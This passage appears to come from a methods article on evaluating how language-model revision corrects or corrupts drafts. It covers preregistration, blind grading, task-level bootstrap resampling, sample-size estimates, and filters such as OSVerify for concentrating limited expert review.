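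The feedback in E and F should be equally informative for every subject. It should also leave out some rubric items, as Lee and colleagues did in one of their RefineBench tests.

Before any model runs, the researcher should write down:

- which differences count as a change of substance
- the rubric, its weights and any pass mark
- how to treat refusals, empty answers and texts that stop partway
- which comparison will decide the main question

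Graders then mark each version separately and in random order, without knowing how the model produced it. The researcher reports the item-level correction and break rates for D, E and the reworded control B, and the shares of drafts that improved, worsened or stayed the same. Experts mark a random sample of drafts and revised versions so the researcher can adjust for grading errors.

Uncertainty has to reflect the number of tasks. Marking 200 tasks on ten rubric items each gives 2,000 marks, but items from the same report tend to pass or fail together. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the 2,000 marks would carry about as much information as 714 independent ones (2,000 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.2). Repeated runs on the same task add even less. The usual solution is to resample whole tasks with replacement thousands of times, keeping all the versions and marks for each task together, and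 see how much the result varies. Fiedler resamples the expert-marked data separately in the same way, so that the interval also reflects uncertainty about the grader.

Even a simple test needs many tasks. In the earlier example, revision corrected 6% of all outputs and corrupted 4%, a net gain of two points. With perfect grading, a researcher would need about 2,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level. With the 95% grader, the researcher would need about 4,250. Many experiments on open-ended revision have used between 50 and 1,000 tasks, which is enough to detect large effects but not a two-point gain.

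### Where to spend expert time

Experts can rarely read every output, so a model has to filter them first. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider difficult research problems for which models produce many solutions but few valid ones. Discarding a valid solution may lose a discovery, while passing an invalid one wastes an expert's time. They therefore limit the share of valid solutions that the filter may reject, then try to make it reject as many invalid ones as possible.

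If p is the share of solutions that are valid, the number of expert reviews for each valid solution that gets through is

1 + [(1 − p) × share of invalid solutions passed] / [p × share of valid solutions passed].

If 5% of the solutions are valid, experts without a filter would read 20 solutions for every valid one. On 100 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a filter based on repeated votes by gpt-oss-120b rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions and at most 5% of valid ones. At those rates, experts would read about 13 solutions for every valid one.

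Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, rejected 70.4%, which would reduce the number to about seven. One part of the system divides a solution into smaller and smaller pieces and proposes errors in each. Another checks each proposed error, which is easier than judging a whole solution, and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.

Across the tests, experts would have had 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than with voting, and 57% fewer after the researchers trained the error checker. The researchers chose the cut-offs using the same problems they used to measure the results, so a filter set in advance might reject more than 5% of valid solutions. The untrained system had no usable setting on the Putnam problems with gpt-oss-120b if it had to keep every valid solution.

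A filter greatly reduces how much experts have to read only when the outputs they are looking for are rare. If 80% of drafts are acceptable, experts read 1.25 drafts for each acceptable one, and a perfect filter could reduce that only to one. In a study of revision, the rare and important cases are usually the corruptions. In the example with 2,000 outputs, 80 were corrupted, so an expert reading pairs of drafts and revisions at random would find one corruption in every 25 pairs. The grader flagged 158 pairs as corruptions, and about 72 of them were real, so an expert who read only the flagged pairs would find one in about every 2.2.

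Experts can't tell from those 158 pairs how many corruptions the grader missed, so they have to spend some of their time on pairs chosen at random from the rest. A sample of only flagged cases would also misrepresent the grader's error rates, unless the researcher weights each pair to reflect its chance of selection.

The random sample should also contain enough of whichever outputs, acceptable or unacceptable, affect the adjustment more. When 80% of outputs are acceptable, an error in the estimated sensitivity affects the result four times as much as an equal error in the estimated specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes allocating the expert marks adaptively to shorten the confidence interval.

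On disputed tasks, adding a second or third rater for each output may help more than adding outputs. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. But one rating with a complete set of options worked as well as three with an incomplete set, so rewriting the question is a cheaper first step than adding raters.
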